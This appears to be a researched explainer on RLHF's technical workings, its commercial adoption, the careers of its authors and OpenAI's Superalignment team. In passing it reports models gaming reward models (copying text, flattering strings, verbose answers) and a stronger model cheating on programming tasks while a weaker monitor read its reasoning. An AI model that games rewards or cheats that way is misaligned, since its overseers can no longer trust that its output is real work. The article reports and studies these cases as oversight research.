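# How RLHF's commercial success changed alignment research and where its researchers work

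## What is RLHF, and how did a safety project become a product method?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. They show people several outputs, ask which is best, and adjust the model to produce more outputs like the ones chosen. In 2022 it became a standard way to turn language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, into assistants for the general public.

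RLHF came out of alignment research, the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what their designers want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the version that current practice descends from. The six researchers worked at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and they presented the method as a step towards telling machines what people want. Less than six years later, it was part of one of the fastest-growing products on the internet. Alignment researchers still disagree about how that affected their field.

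### How the method works

RLHF starts from a language model that has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Everything after that stage is called post-training, and RLHF is one part of it. The model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person, usually a paid contractor, marks the best one. Once the developers have thousands of these choices, they use them to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model replaces the human raters at this stage because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than any company could pay people to make.

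To fit the reward model, developers minimise a quantity called the loss. For one comparison between two answers, in the form that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used, it is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the person preferred, y⁻ is the answer the person rejected, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for an answer y, and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The expression inside the logarithm is therefore the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would pick y⁺ over y⁻, and the loss is small when that estimate is close to 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an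 estimate of how often one will beat the other.

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the night sky is dark. Answer A is two sentences long and answer B is a page long. The contractor prefers A, but the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5. The difference is −1, so the estimated chance that a person picks A is σ(−1), or about 0.27, and the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is +1, the estimated chance rises to 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would not change the loss.

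The language model itself trains towards a different objective, which developers try to make as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training produces answer y to prompt x. E is an average over the prompts in the training set and the answers that the model in training writes to them. The second average, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from π₀. Developers choose the positive number β, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift.

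If β is 0.2 and the model in training is eight times as likely to write answer A as the starting model was, the penalty is 0.2 × log 8, or about 0.42, which reduces A's score from 1.5 to 1.08. An odd string of flattering phrases might score 2.0 with the reward model, but if the language model had to become a thousand times as likely to write it, the penalty would be 1.38 and the net score only 0.62, so training favours A. A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles the text people compared. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty partly to keep the language model from producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

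### From simulated robots to customers

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems for goals that nobody knows how to state as a reward function. Their example was a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Any simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will only approximate the task, and a robot trained on it may score well without doing what anyone wanted. The researchers linked this problem directly to worries about misaligned AI. In their experiments, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The systems learned most of the original tasks with between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time, and people had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the systems did. About an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Learning from human ratings was an old idea, as the paper's survey of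 earlier work shows, and the researchers claimed novelty mainly for making it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They argued that people express complicated values in words, so reinforcement learning has to work on text if it is to be practical and safe in the real world. With 5,000 comparisons, they taught a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the team called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. The contractors who rated the summaries liked them, but may have been using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The models had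 learned what the contractors approved of, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. On one of the summarisation tasks, the researchers' own choices matched the contractors' only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for picking at random among the four options.

Stiennon and colleagues devoted much of the next paper to closing that gap. They objected that ordinary training, in which a model imitates human summaries, teaches it to copy bad summaries as well as good ones and penalises an invented fact no more than a clumsy synonym. The existing automatic scores were also poor proxies for quality. The researchers trained their contractors closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contractors and researchers agreed on up to 77 per cent of two-way choices, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred summaries from a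 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on such comparisons to the human-written originals 61 per cent of the time. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) For a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43 per cent. The researchers still explained their work in terms of safety, writing that a summariser's mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems would be subtler and more dangerous.

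With InstructGPT, most of the prompts now came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that developers could rent through OpenAI's programming interface (API). GPT-3 was good at continuing text but bad at following instructions, because it had been trained to predict the next word on a web page, which is a different task. The team hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful outputs. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team first trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons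 from each. The team trained the reward model on those rankings, then ran a last round of reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

The main result, which people still quote, is that raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the models had not just learned the tastes of the 40 people who produced it. The preference also held on prompts that customers had written for the older GPT-3 models.

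The experiment's evidence about safety is much more mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. They produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction. When explicitly asked for toxic text, they produced much more toxic outputs than GPT-3. They were no less biased on the standard tests. InstructGPT models generally beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the famous comparison did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Some of these results follow from a choice the team disclosed. It told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first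 only in the final evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues call a model "aligned" if it acts in accordance with the user's intentions, which in practice they measured by which answer a contractor preferred. They acknowledge that this aligns a model to a specific group (contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions, paying customers) and that their work doesn't address the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. They defend the approach by arguing that work on present models quickly shows what succeeds and what fails, and that several proposals for aligning more powerful systems build on RLHF.

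### The alignment tax

Alignment researchers have long feared that companies will not adopt a safety method that makes their product worse. The performance a model loses through alignment is called an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues found such a tax when their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests after RLHF, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to a short passage), and a set of French-to-English translations.

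Raising β, to hold the model closer to its starting point, reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better, because the model kept practising next-word prediction while it learned to score well on the reward model. This reduced the losses on every test and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on DROP, a later version of SQuAD and translation. The InstructGPT paper called RLHF a "low-tax" technique, meaning that alignment took little away from the model's other abilities, and its results seem to support that. Customers arguably gained overall, because they preferred to use the aligned model, so RLHF could get into a product without a safety argument.

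OpenAI had already put the method into a product. On 27 January 2022, some weeks before the paper appeared, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default language models on its API, after more than a year in beta testing. The company described this as the first time its alignment research "has been applied to our product", and presented the result as safer, more helpful and more aligned. The announcement was more optimistic than the paper about the alignment tax, saying that there was no need to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests. A footnote adds that the deployed models were trained on the same human feedback data as the paper's models, with a "similar but slightly different training method".

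ChatGPT followed at the end of November 2022. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT but a slightly different way of collecting data, in which contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. The company wanted a model that could hold a dialogue, answer follow-up questions and turn down improper requests, and it sought the public's feedback on where the model failed. It already knew of some failures that came from the raters, such as long-winded answers, which arose partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that the service reached 100 million users in January, two months after launch. The release also brought a newer underlying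 model, a chat format and free access on the web, so its popularity can't be credited to RLHF alone.

### RLHF in 2026

By 2026 RLHF is one part of a longer post-training process. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture by a researcher who builds openly released models, describes two large changes. Another model now does much of the comparing of answers that people once did, which is called AI feedback. And on tasks with checkable answers, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass its tests, developers drop the learned reward model and reward the correct result directly, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, say this kind of training became the centrepiece in 2025, with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Developers now mix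 several sorts of reward, and a clean split is rare in practice, according to *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture in the same course. Preference data is still in use at the frontier. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists it among the material for reinforcement learning, though such data can come from people or from AI judges. Lambert, who is well placed to judge but is only one practitioner, thinks human preferences are still used but are no longer the centre of the industry's attention.

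### What the two sides claim

Critics of RLHF's success make three claims. One is that it drew safety researchers into product work. Product work here means work whose main purpose is to make a model that customers will use, whatever the researcher's motive. If the claim is right, career records and company reorganisations after 2022 should show more people moving from safety research to product teams than ordinary turnover would explain. Researchers who stayed in safety research, or who left product teams for safety teams, would count against it.

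Another claim is that RLHF narrowed alignment research to behavioural training, which rewards or corrects a model's outputs without examining its internal workings. Supporting this claim requires evidence that other lines of research declined, such as interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, or scalable oversight, which looks for reliable ways to judge outputs that unaided people cannot evaluate. A large number of RLHF papers would not be enough, because a growing field can add one kind of work without reducing the others.

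Critics also say that companies count feedback tuning as safety spending, which lets them report a large commitment to safety while paying for something that sells. They sometimes call this safetywashing, which means presenting general improvements in capability as progress in safety. Testing this claim requires companies to disclose how much they spend on safety and what they include in that figure.

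Defenders answer that RLHF gave alignment researchers influence over how companies build models, money for their work, and access to frontier models, the most capable of their time. If so, there should be alignment researchers in posts with real authority, larger budgets for research with no immediate commercial use, and experiments that outsiders could not have run. Defenders and critics could both be right, since moving to a product team might give a researcher influence but take them away from safety research. Both sides' claims about cause also depend on whether companies would have adopted something like RLHF anyway.

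## Did RLHF's success draw safety researchers into product work?

By the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, some of OpenAI's safety researchers were already preparing RLHF for customers. ChatGPT's success therefore cannot have drawn them into product work, but it may have kept them there, and it may have drawn in people who came to AI safety later. Career records can partly test both possibilities, though they show where people went more reliably than why.

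### The team that developed RLHF

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, recounted the project's history in January 2023. He had been writing about training AI systems on human evaluations since 2015, and he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. For the first experiment, he considered using a program instead of people to supply the judgments, which would have shown only that a system could learn from a practical number of them. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using people from the start would be more convincing.

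Christiano meant RLHF to be a first step toward iterated amplification, in which a person judges hard problems with help from AI systems that each handle part of the work. He planned a version of RLHF for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but later estimated that both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. In mid-2017 he and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried RLHF on an older kind of language model, but the results did not look good enough to justify a bigger attempt.

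Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around that time with a similar plan. He wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He was also more confident than Christiano that they should work on language models. In 2018 he started a larger team to train language models on human feedback. Irving calls it the Reflection Team in *Why I joined AISI*. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure while others at OpenAI were still developing GPT-2. It finished its first project, the one that produced the "smart copiers", in 2019.

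Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. Under him, the team did the summarisation work that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020, and refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team. Others pursued the direction Christiano and Irving had wanted from the beginning, running experiments in which people needed AI systems to solve parts of a task for them. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over the alignment team.

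Lowe is the clearest example in this history of a safety researcher who moved into product work, but even in his case the two kinds of work were hard to separate. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team and named Lowe and Leike as its leads. Because the people who built the commercial model were officially alignment researchers, a count of job titles at OpenAI in those years would not have shown the shift to product work.

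### Where the authors went

Twenty-eight different people wrote the 2017, 2020 and 2022 papers. The table sorts nine of them by their latest job confirmed in public records. It leaves out the other nineteen, whose careers have not yet been checked. Many of them probably have public profiles, so "not traced" does not suggest that they left the field.

| Latest confirmed work | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
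| Product post-training | 1 | Ryan Lowe (has left OpenAI, next post not traced) |
| Other safety work at a lab | 3 | Jan Leike; Jeff Wu (left OpenAI in 2024, next post not traced); Amanda Askell (at Anthropic by 2022) |
| Independent safety research | 1 | Daniel Ziegler (has left METR, next post not traced) |
| Government | 1 | Paul Christiano |
| Other | 3 | Dario Amodei and Tom Brown (founders of Anthropic); John Schulman (start-up, role unknown in February 2025) |
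| Not traced | 19 | |

Christiano's later career has had little to do with products. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, then joined the government. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, a staff page at the US standards agency, lists him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he was to design and run tests of frontier models. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is a senior adviser. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls his former employer, OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. In his government post he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

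Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined its competitor Anthropic. Fortune (2024) quoted his announcement that his new team would work on scalable oversight, automating alignment research, and weak-to-strong generalization (what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor). Jeff Wu, who worked on the summarisation paper and InstructGPT, was also still in safety research years later. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, names him among the staff who left that year and had worked on the risks of future, much more capable AI.

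Daniel Ziegler moved from RLHF to safety research outside the large companies. He spent three years at OpenAI building RLHF and GPT-3, according to *Daniel Ziegler*, a staff page at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He then spent two years at Redwood Research, another nonprofit, on adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail) and other alignment projects, and afterwards led METR's research on AI agents. He has since left METR, but *Daniel M. Ziegler*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists a 2025 paper he wrote with Leike, Chris Olah (an interpretability researcher) and many others.

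Askell's career is harder to classify. She worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, but by the time the paper came out she was at Anthropic, where she and her colleagues had proposed building language assistants as a way to study alignment. Anthropic also sells an assistant, so her work could reasonably be classified as product post-training if careers are sorted by what the company earns from them.

Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who both worked on the first RLHF paper, were among the seven former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. They went on to lead a company that trains and sells frontier models. Critics could fairly call this the largest transfer of safety researchers into commerce so far. But it happened before RLHF had made anyone much money, and founding a company is a different decision from joining a product team.

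Irving is not in the table because he wrote none of the three papers. He led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. In December 2023 he accepted a job as a research director at the British government's AI Security Institute, and he started the following April. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls it his favourite job to date and gives family reasons for leaving. In a 2026 interview, the careers charity 80,000 Hours introduces him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning AI far more capable than people.

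Three of the four people who led the RLHF team or its product offshoot, Irving, Christiano and Leike, went on to other safety work. This is fairly strong evidence that commercial success did not draw the method's leaders away from safety. The evidence about everyone else is weak, because the nine traced authors are mostly people whose departures made the news or whose later employers work on safety. Someone who stayed in a post-training team would be much less visible. Nineteen authors remain untraced, so the number in product post-training could be anything from one to twenty.

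### John Schulman's moves

Schulman co-founded OpenAI and was first author of the paper that introduced proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm that both the summarisation team and the InstructGPT team used. He was also one of InstructGPT's twenty authors, and alignment researchers generally credit his team with building ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* reports that his duties at OpenAI included post-training and, as head of alignment science, safety, so for a time he was responsible for both making the product work and making it safe.

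John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. In a note to colleagues, which he also posted on X, he said he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He expected to do research at Anthropic alongside people who were deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. He said the decision was personal and that he was not leaving for lack of support, since OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research.

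The praise for OpenAI's leaders in Schulman's note proves little, because a founder who leaves on good terms has every reason to be kind about the company. His stated reasons for leaving are more informative, because saying that he needed to move to a competitor to concentrate on alignment was not obviously flattering to OpenAI. Goldman listed him among the safety departures of 2024 in an article that quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who attributed the exits to people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Kokotajlo also said that he could not speak to everyone's reasons, and the ones Schulman gave don't match his explanation.

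Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. In February 2025, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, citing two anonymous sources, that he was joining the new company of OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Schulman did not respond to her request for comment, and she could not establish why he had left Anthropic or what he would do next. The start-up had not yet announced a clear product direction. Schulman had moved to Anthropic to work on alignment, but because his reason for leaving is unknown, his departure does not show that he was pulled away from alignment research again.

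### Where newcomers go

The inventors of RLHF are a small group who chose their careers before the method made money. If that commercial success changed where safety researchers work, the effect should be larger among people who entered the field after 2022 and could choose between employers.

Many of them came through MATS, a twelve-week research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers. In its advertisement for the summer of 2026, MATS said it had trained more than 450 researchers. It reported that, of those who finished before 2025, 80 per cent were working directly in AI safety or security and 10 per cent had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. MATS published these figures while recruiting, and "directly in AI safety" could include a job improving a commercial model's behaviour at a frontier lab.

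A more detailed survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, 106 of which MATS broke down by cohort. In every cohort, at least 83 per cent of respondents were counted as working at an AI safety organisation. Another column, headed "frontier lab", has figures from 50 to 100 per cent. In the most recent cohort, 94 per cent fell under the safety heading and 100 per cent under the lab heading, so nearly everyone must have been counted under both. Because MATS does not define the lab column, its figures cannot be taken as the share of alumni whom labs employ. MATS also warns that the people who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful.

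A rough estimate from a wider group addresses the question more directly. About 30 of some 650 alumni and current participants of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including MATS, were working at frontier labs outside the explicit safety teams, or 4.5 per cent. The estimate relied partly on AI tools to extract career data and partly on one person's judgment of what counts as safety work, so it could easily be off by a few points. Even so, an error of that size would leave product work far from the usual destination for these people.

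Only three of the MATS alumni who had finished before the winter of 2023–24 told the programme that they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. Pretraining comes before any RLHF, so a job in feedback tuning isn't what took those two into building models.

Employers' hiring habits help explain the low number. In interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety described research and implementation at the frontier companies as separate jobs. Researchers try out new ideas, and implementers have to put those ideas into a model, for example to reduce harmful answers, without making it worse at other tasks such as coding or following instructions. Implementation is close to what critics mean by product work. It requires senior engineering skills, and the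 labs fill these jobs mainly with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. Graduates of a safety fellowship are at a disadvantage unless they have special expertise, such as in evaluating language models, or a strong commitment to the lab's mission. For research posts, employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda.

Pay probably affects the choice between a lab and independent work more than the choice between safety and product work. MATS gives its fellows $15,000 for twelve weeks, plus $12,000 for computing. The stipend is equivalent to about $65,000 a year, although it is a poor guide to what independent researchers earn later. People who worry about the labs' influence over the field list high salaries among the attractions of a lab job, along with prestige and the chance to shape the companies building the most capable systems.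 But labs also pay their safety researchers. Showing that money draws people from safety into product work would require comparing alignment and post-training jobs at the same company and level of seniority.

### What "drew" could mean

The claim that RLHF drew safety researchers into product work conflates several things that could have happened to a researcher. On the evidence so far, those who changed what they did were Lowe, the colleagues who joined him in applying RLHF to OpenAI's products, and perhaps some of the nineteen untraced authors. Their move was a real loss to a field that was very small in 2021, but it involved a handful of people.

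Other researchers kept doing the same work as it became more valuable. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning before RLHF reached customers, and chatbots turned out to need that specialty. In early 2023 alignment researchers speculated about his motives and argued about what he might have done differently. One critic of RLHF thought that Schulman cared about safety and would have avoided the method if someone had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to selling language models. A defender of RLHF doubted this, because Schulman liked to make useful things.

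Even Lowe's move looks smaller when we compare the two papers he worked on. In 2020 he and his colleagues used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. In 2022 they used it again on a much wider range of requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers. Lowe had moved into product work as defined so far, by the work's main purpose, but his daily research had changed much less.

Some people joined post-training teams without ever having done safety research. They may well account for most of the growth in feedback tuning after 2022, since labs staff their implementation jobs mostly with their own engineers. Their arrival makes safety researchers a smaller share of the people who work on RLHF, but it does not take anyone away from safety research. Even if post-training teams grew faster than safety teams, that would not establish the critics' claim that RLHF's success drew safety researchers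 into product work.

The career records give much better support to a different claim, that the labs themselves drew safety researchers, and did so early. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) introduces an interview with Ziegler, who had dropped out of a doctorate at Stanford, enjoyed building things and wanted to help shape how AI developed. He thought his best option might be an engineering job at an organisation dedicated to aligning AI with human interests, and he applied to OpenAI. There was no commercial RLHF at the time. Six years later, when Leike changed companies, Fortune suggested that distrust of OpenAI over safety might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to recruit. In both years, a company that builds frontier models could attract a safety researcher by offering safety work.

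This matters to the critics' case because some alignment researchers think the harm was done when safety researchers joined the labs. One of them did not think RLHF had done much damage, but saw a serious argument against safety-minded people helping to train language models at all. Ziegler worked on GPT-3 as well as on RLHF. If that argument is right, the important decision was to join a company that builds such models, and later moving from its alignment team to its product team would add comparatively little harm.

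### Does product engineering prepare people for alignment work?

Christiano defends the practical work by arguing that turning an idea into a working system teaches skills that alignment researchers will need again. More ambitious methods, such as debate, also learn a reward from an expensive overseer, so people who have made RLHF work have already dealt with some of the engineering. He thinks the experience carries over even to alignment methods that look nothing like RLHF. He argues that if the field avoided every problem whose solution made AI more useful, it might do no engineering at all, and would then have great trouble putting its ideas into practice.

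Christiano illustrates this with his long disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano answers that some are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that someone who had built such systems would know complicated things become possible in small steps.

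Ziegler's career fits this defence well, since he went from RLHF at OpenAI to adversarial training at Redwood and then to research on agents at METR. But one career is weak evidence, and he worked on RLHF in a research team before the method reached customers. The defence would be stronger if members of Lowe's product team had later applied what they learned to harder alignment problems, but most of their later careers have not yet been traced.

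The timing of the early RLHF work is also a problem. One researcher who otherwise defended that work had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models that were mid-sized for 2020, but later estimated that the models had to be roughly a hundred times larger. People who learned the engineering in 2019 had to wait years to use it for its intended purpose. On that view, alignment researchers could have let others develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at small scale.

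Christiano's argument is most persuasive about the last stage of the work, which is putting an alignment method into a frontier model without breaking anything else. Nobody can practise that outside a frontier lab. But the labs already give such jobs mostly to their own engineers, so anyone making this argument also has to explain why alignment researchers should learn to do the work themselves instead of handing a finished method to people who do it every day.

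## What happened to the safety teams that were meant to look beyond RLHF?

In July 2023, seven months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI set up a team to prepare for the point at which RLHF would stop working. The method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a model writes ten thousand lines of code with a security hole that no rater can find. If the raters prefer that program because it runs faster, RLHF will make similar programs more likely. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, wrote that people would not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so RLHF and the other alignment methods of the time would not work for such "superintelligence."

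Leike and Sutskever led the new team, called Superalignment, and gave it four years to solve the problem. They wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast computing power to run it on the harder problem of aligning its successors. To train it, they planned to have AI systems help people judge difficult work, and to study how a model trained on tasks people can supervise behaves on tasks they can't. They also planned automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in a model's internal computations. As a final check, they would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether their methods could detect the misalignment.

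OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and staffed the team from its earlier alignment team and other parts of the company. Other employees kept working on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Superalignment was therefore a dedicated safety team, meaning a team that has its own leader and staff and whose stated task is future or severe AI risk. OpenAI began this effort, its most ambitious attempt to move beyond RLHF, after the method had become a commercial success, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' story.

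### Ten months of research

The team's best-known result came in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. They had no superhuman model to test, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. Then they measured how far the strong model had risen above its supervisor:

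performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the score the same model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right and the student gets 70, with a ceiling of 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the weak model and the ceiling.

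On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. It recovered more when the researchers changed the training to let it keep its confident answers where the labels disagreed. In the same experiment on ChatGPT reward models, however, the strong model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The researchers thought this suggested that RLHF might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. This result was the first direct experimental support for the assumption behind the team, though the analogy is imperfect. For instance, a strong model may find human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's, which would make the real problem harder than the experiment.

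Two more papers that Leike co-wrote appeared in June 2024, after he had left OpenAI. In one, OpenAI researchers broke GPT-4's internal activity down into 16 million patterns, some of which people could interpret. In the other, they used RLHF to train models to point out bugs in code so that human reviewers would miss fewer of them. This is close to the use Christiano had first planned for RLHF. By then OpenAI had already closed the team, ten months into a four-year plan, which was too early to tell whether the plan could have succeeded.

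### Leike's resignation

Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that Leike followed within hours. Sutskever said publicly that he was confident in OpenAI's leaders, but Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with them about the company's priorities and had finally reached a breaking point. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a phrase that newspapers repeated. He also said that his team had at times struggled to get computing power and that its research had become harder and harder to do. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment.

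Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then defended OpenAI's record in a longer statement and promised to continue safety research on near-term and long-term problems. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other research teams, describing this as integrating their work more deeply into its research. It also set up a committee to make recommendations on safety and security across the company.

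Leike complained about products taking priority in general. He had co-led InstructGPT, so he was hardly an opponent of feedback tuning. RLHF had helped to create the products he was complaining about, but so had larger models and heavy investment, and he did not separate their effects in anything he wrote. He was also one party to a dispute, but his account is better evidence than most resignations provide because he named a specific obstacle to his team's work and Altman accepted part of the criticism.

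Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 were left. AGI means AI that can do most of the work people do. The figures are Kokotajlo's estimate, made four months after he left the company, and he did not publish a list.

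Goldman's article listed ten people who had left, which makes a large loss believable but doesn't confirm the total. Five of them (Burns, Kirchner, Leike, Sutskever and Wu) were among the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper. But Kokotajlo himself said that some of the people who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

At least two researchers who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, were still publishing safety research from OpenAI in March 2025. With colleagues, they used a weaker model to read a stronger model's written reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. This was close to Superalignment's original problem, though OpenAI no longer had a team of that name.

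### The teams that came afterwards

OpenAI closed or reorganised several more groups over the next two years. These groups did quite different jobs, and most were not looking for a successor to RLHF, though press accounts often list them together as disbanded safety teams.

AGI Readiness was mainly a policy team that advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for much more capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI divided his staff among other departments. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, he gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving and wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. Kokotajlo had also complained about publication, describing a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risk and a growing say for the company's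 communications and lobbying staff in what could be published. Their complaints support the view that independent work on long-term risk had become harder at OpenAI, but the closure of a policy team is poor evidence that technical alignment research had narrowed.

Of these teams, journalists most often misdescribe Mission Alignment. Altman announced it in September 2024 with Joshua Achiam as its leader. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By February 2026 OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo said it seemed to be.

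Platformer's description does not support that, because promoting a company's mission is a different job from inventing ways to supervise superhuman systems. The confusion probably came partly from the team's name and partly from early coverage. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) described Mission Alignment's work in words taken from the blog and a job posting of OpenAI's Alignment team. That was a separate group that did technical research, and it still existed after Mission Alignment was disbanded.

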